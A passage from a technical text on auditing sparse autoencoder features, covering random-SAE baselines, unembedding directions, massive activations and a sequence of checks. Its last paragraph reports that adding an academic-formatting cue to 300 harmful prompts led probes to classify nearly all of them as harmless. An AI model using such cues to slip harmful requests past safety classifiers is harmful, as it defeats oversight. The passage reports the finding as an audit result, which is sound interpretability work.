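A feature that predicts a label well may not correspond to a concept that the SAE learned. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by comparing ordinary SAEs with partly random versions. One version kept the decoder directions at their random starting values, and another did the same with the encoder weights. A third let each decoder direction move, but only while its cosine with its starting value stayed at 0.8 or more. In the summary results, these versions nearly matched ordinary SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.87 against 0.90 on the accuracy of feature descriptions.

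The researchers attribute the probing result to the number of features, since some of tens of thousands will match a concept by chance. This is geometrically plausible, because the best of many random directions can separate two classes much better than a typical one, which hardly separates them at all. For example, suppose the class means are 10 standard deviations apart and each class varies equally in all 2,304 dimensions of a Gemma-2-2B activation. The best of 73,728 random directions, as many as these SAEs have features, then reaches an AUC of about 0.74.

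But the three versions differ in how random they are. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a learned component 0.6 times its length. With a random decoder, the encoder still learns when each feature should fire. Only a random encoder makes the firing pattern largely random, so it matters most when comparing firing between classes. With 225 active features, the random-encoder version scored 0.65 in probing, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary SAE and 0.50 for guessing. Its features were also much harder to describe. Only about 30 percent had a description accuracy above 0.7, whereas the ordinary SAE averaged 0.90.

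*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a similar result without training an SAE. It takes its directions from the unembedding matrix, the weights that convert a language model's last activation into scores for the next token. On four probing datasets, these directions kept 92 to 100 percent of a trained SAE's accuracy above chance, and matched the SAE when the probe could use 50 features. The directions aren't random, since each belongs to a token, but the result shows that a good probing score doesn't require learned features.

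Chanin seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In the artificial test with 16,384 known directions, SAEs with better dictionaries generally got better sparse-probing scores. For tasks that depended on single directions the SAE was large enough to represent, the rank correlation between score and dictionary quality was 0.70 for one-feature probes and 0.76 for four-feature probes. For directions the SAE was too small to represent, where a good score would be suspicious, the correlations were only 0.01 and 0.23.

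Chanin's correlations show that probing scores can help rank SAEs, but the random baselines show that a good score doesn't prove that an SAE found real concepts. Noise may also have hidden some of the difference that Korznikov and colleagues were looking for. On the benchmark they used, which has five kinds of task and one feature per probe, Chanin estimates that two single runs must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. That is more than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72. For the version with 113 datasets, a difference of 0.004 is enough.

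Chanin's test also gives only limited support for audits. The correlations are with the quality of the decoder directions. Correlations with how accurately features fired were weaker, and the correlation was negative (−0.22) for single-direction tasks with 16 features. A mediocre dictionary can also produce a nearly perfect probe. With 16 features, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 on the single-direction tasks, even though the average cosine between its directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

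### Massive activations

In many language models, a few entries of the activation become extremely large on certain tokens, often the first token of a text. These massive activations can place most of the variance along a single direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that this distorts two common ways of judging an SAE.

One is the share of variance that the SAE explains. If a fraction w of the variance lies along the dominant direction and the SAE reconstructs that part almost perfectly, then

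unexplained share of the rest ≈ unexplained share of the total / (1 − w)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is about 0.999. The study's SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside w unexplained. A dataset's cues could easily lie in that unexplained third, despite the almost perfect total score.

The effect of ablating a feature can also be misleading. A TopK SAE can rebuild the dominant direction by combining several features whose other components cancel out. Many combinations work equally well, so training runs produce different ones. Removing one of the features breaks the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, which makes the feature look important. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

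Delisle and Tan correct this by removing the dominant direction from the activations before training and adding it back after reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. For an existing SAE, they leave out features whose squared cosine with the dominant direction is 0.01 or more. This helps about as much and excludes less than 4 percent of the active features.

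Correcting the SAEs hardly changed sparse probing. On four text-classification datasets, 20-feature probes on the corrected SAEs differed from those on the ordinary SAEs by less than one percentage point on average for every model. The largest differences on a single dataset were 2.4 points in favour of the ordinary SAE and 3.1 in favour of the corrected one. Massive activations are therefore a bigger problem when ranking features by ablation inside the model than when selecting them for a probe. The problem also depends on the SAE and the model, and it didn't appear in ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty or in the two Gemma 2 models.

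### Checks in order of cost

Probing the reconstruction error is the check that takes the least work, because the researcher already has the activations and the SAE's output and only has to subtract one from the other and fit another logistic regression. If adding the error clearly improves a probe on all the features, the feature list is incomplete, and the researcher can look for the missing cue in the texts with the highest error-probe scores.

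The next check is to repeat the class comparison with a second SAE. Public collections make this easy for some models. For others, training a second SAE takes a moderate amount of compute. Each SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained took about 12 hours on one A100 processor. The two SAEs should differ in design or width as well as in random seed, so that they are less likely to miss the same cues. Feature numbers don't correspond between SAEs, so the comparison should be between the cues found with each one. A cue found with both is unlikely to be an artifact of one SAE, although both could still miss the same rare cue.

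Testing a feature on edited text takes the most human work, because someone has to write or check the edits. The researcher adds the suspected cue to some texts, removes it from others, and includes near misses such as translations or author lists without Italian names. The feature's activation should change with the cue and not with the other edits. The same edits can test the probe. When Bricken and colleagues added their academic-formatting cue to 300 harmful prompts, both the SAE probe and the raw-activation probe classified almost all of them as harmless.
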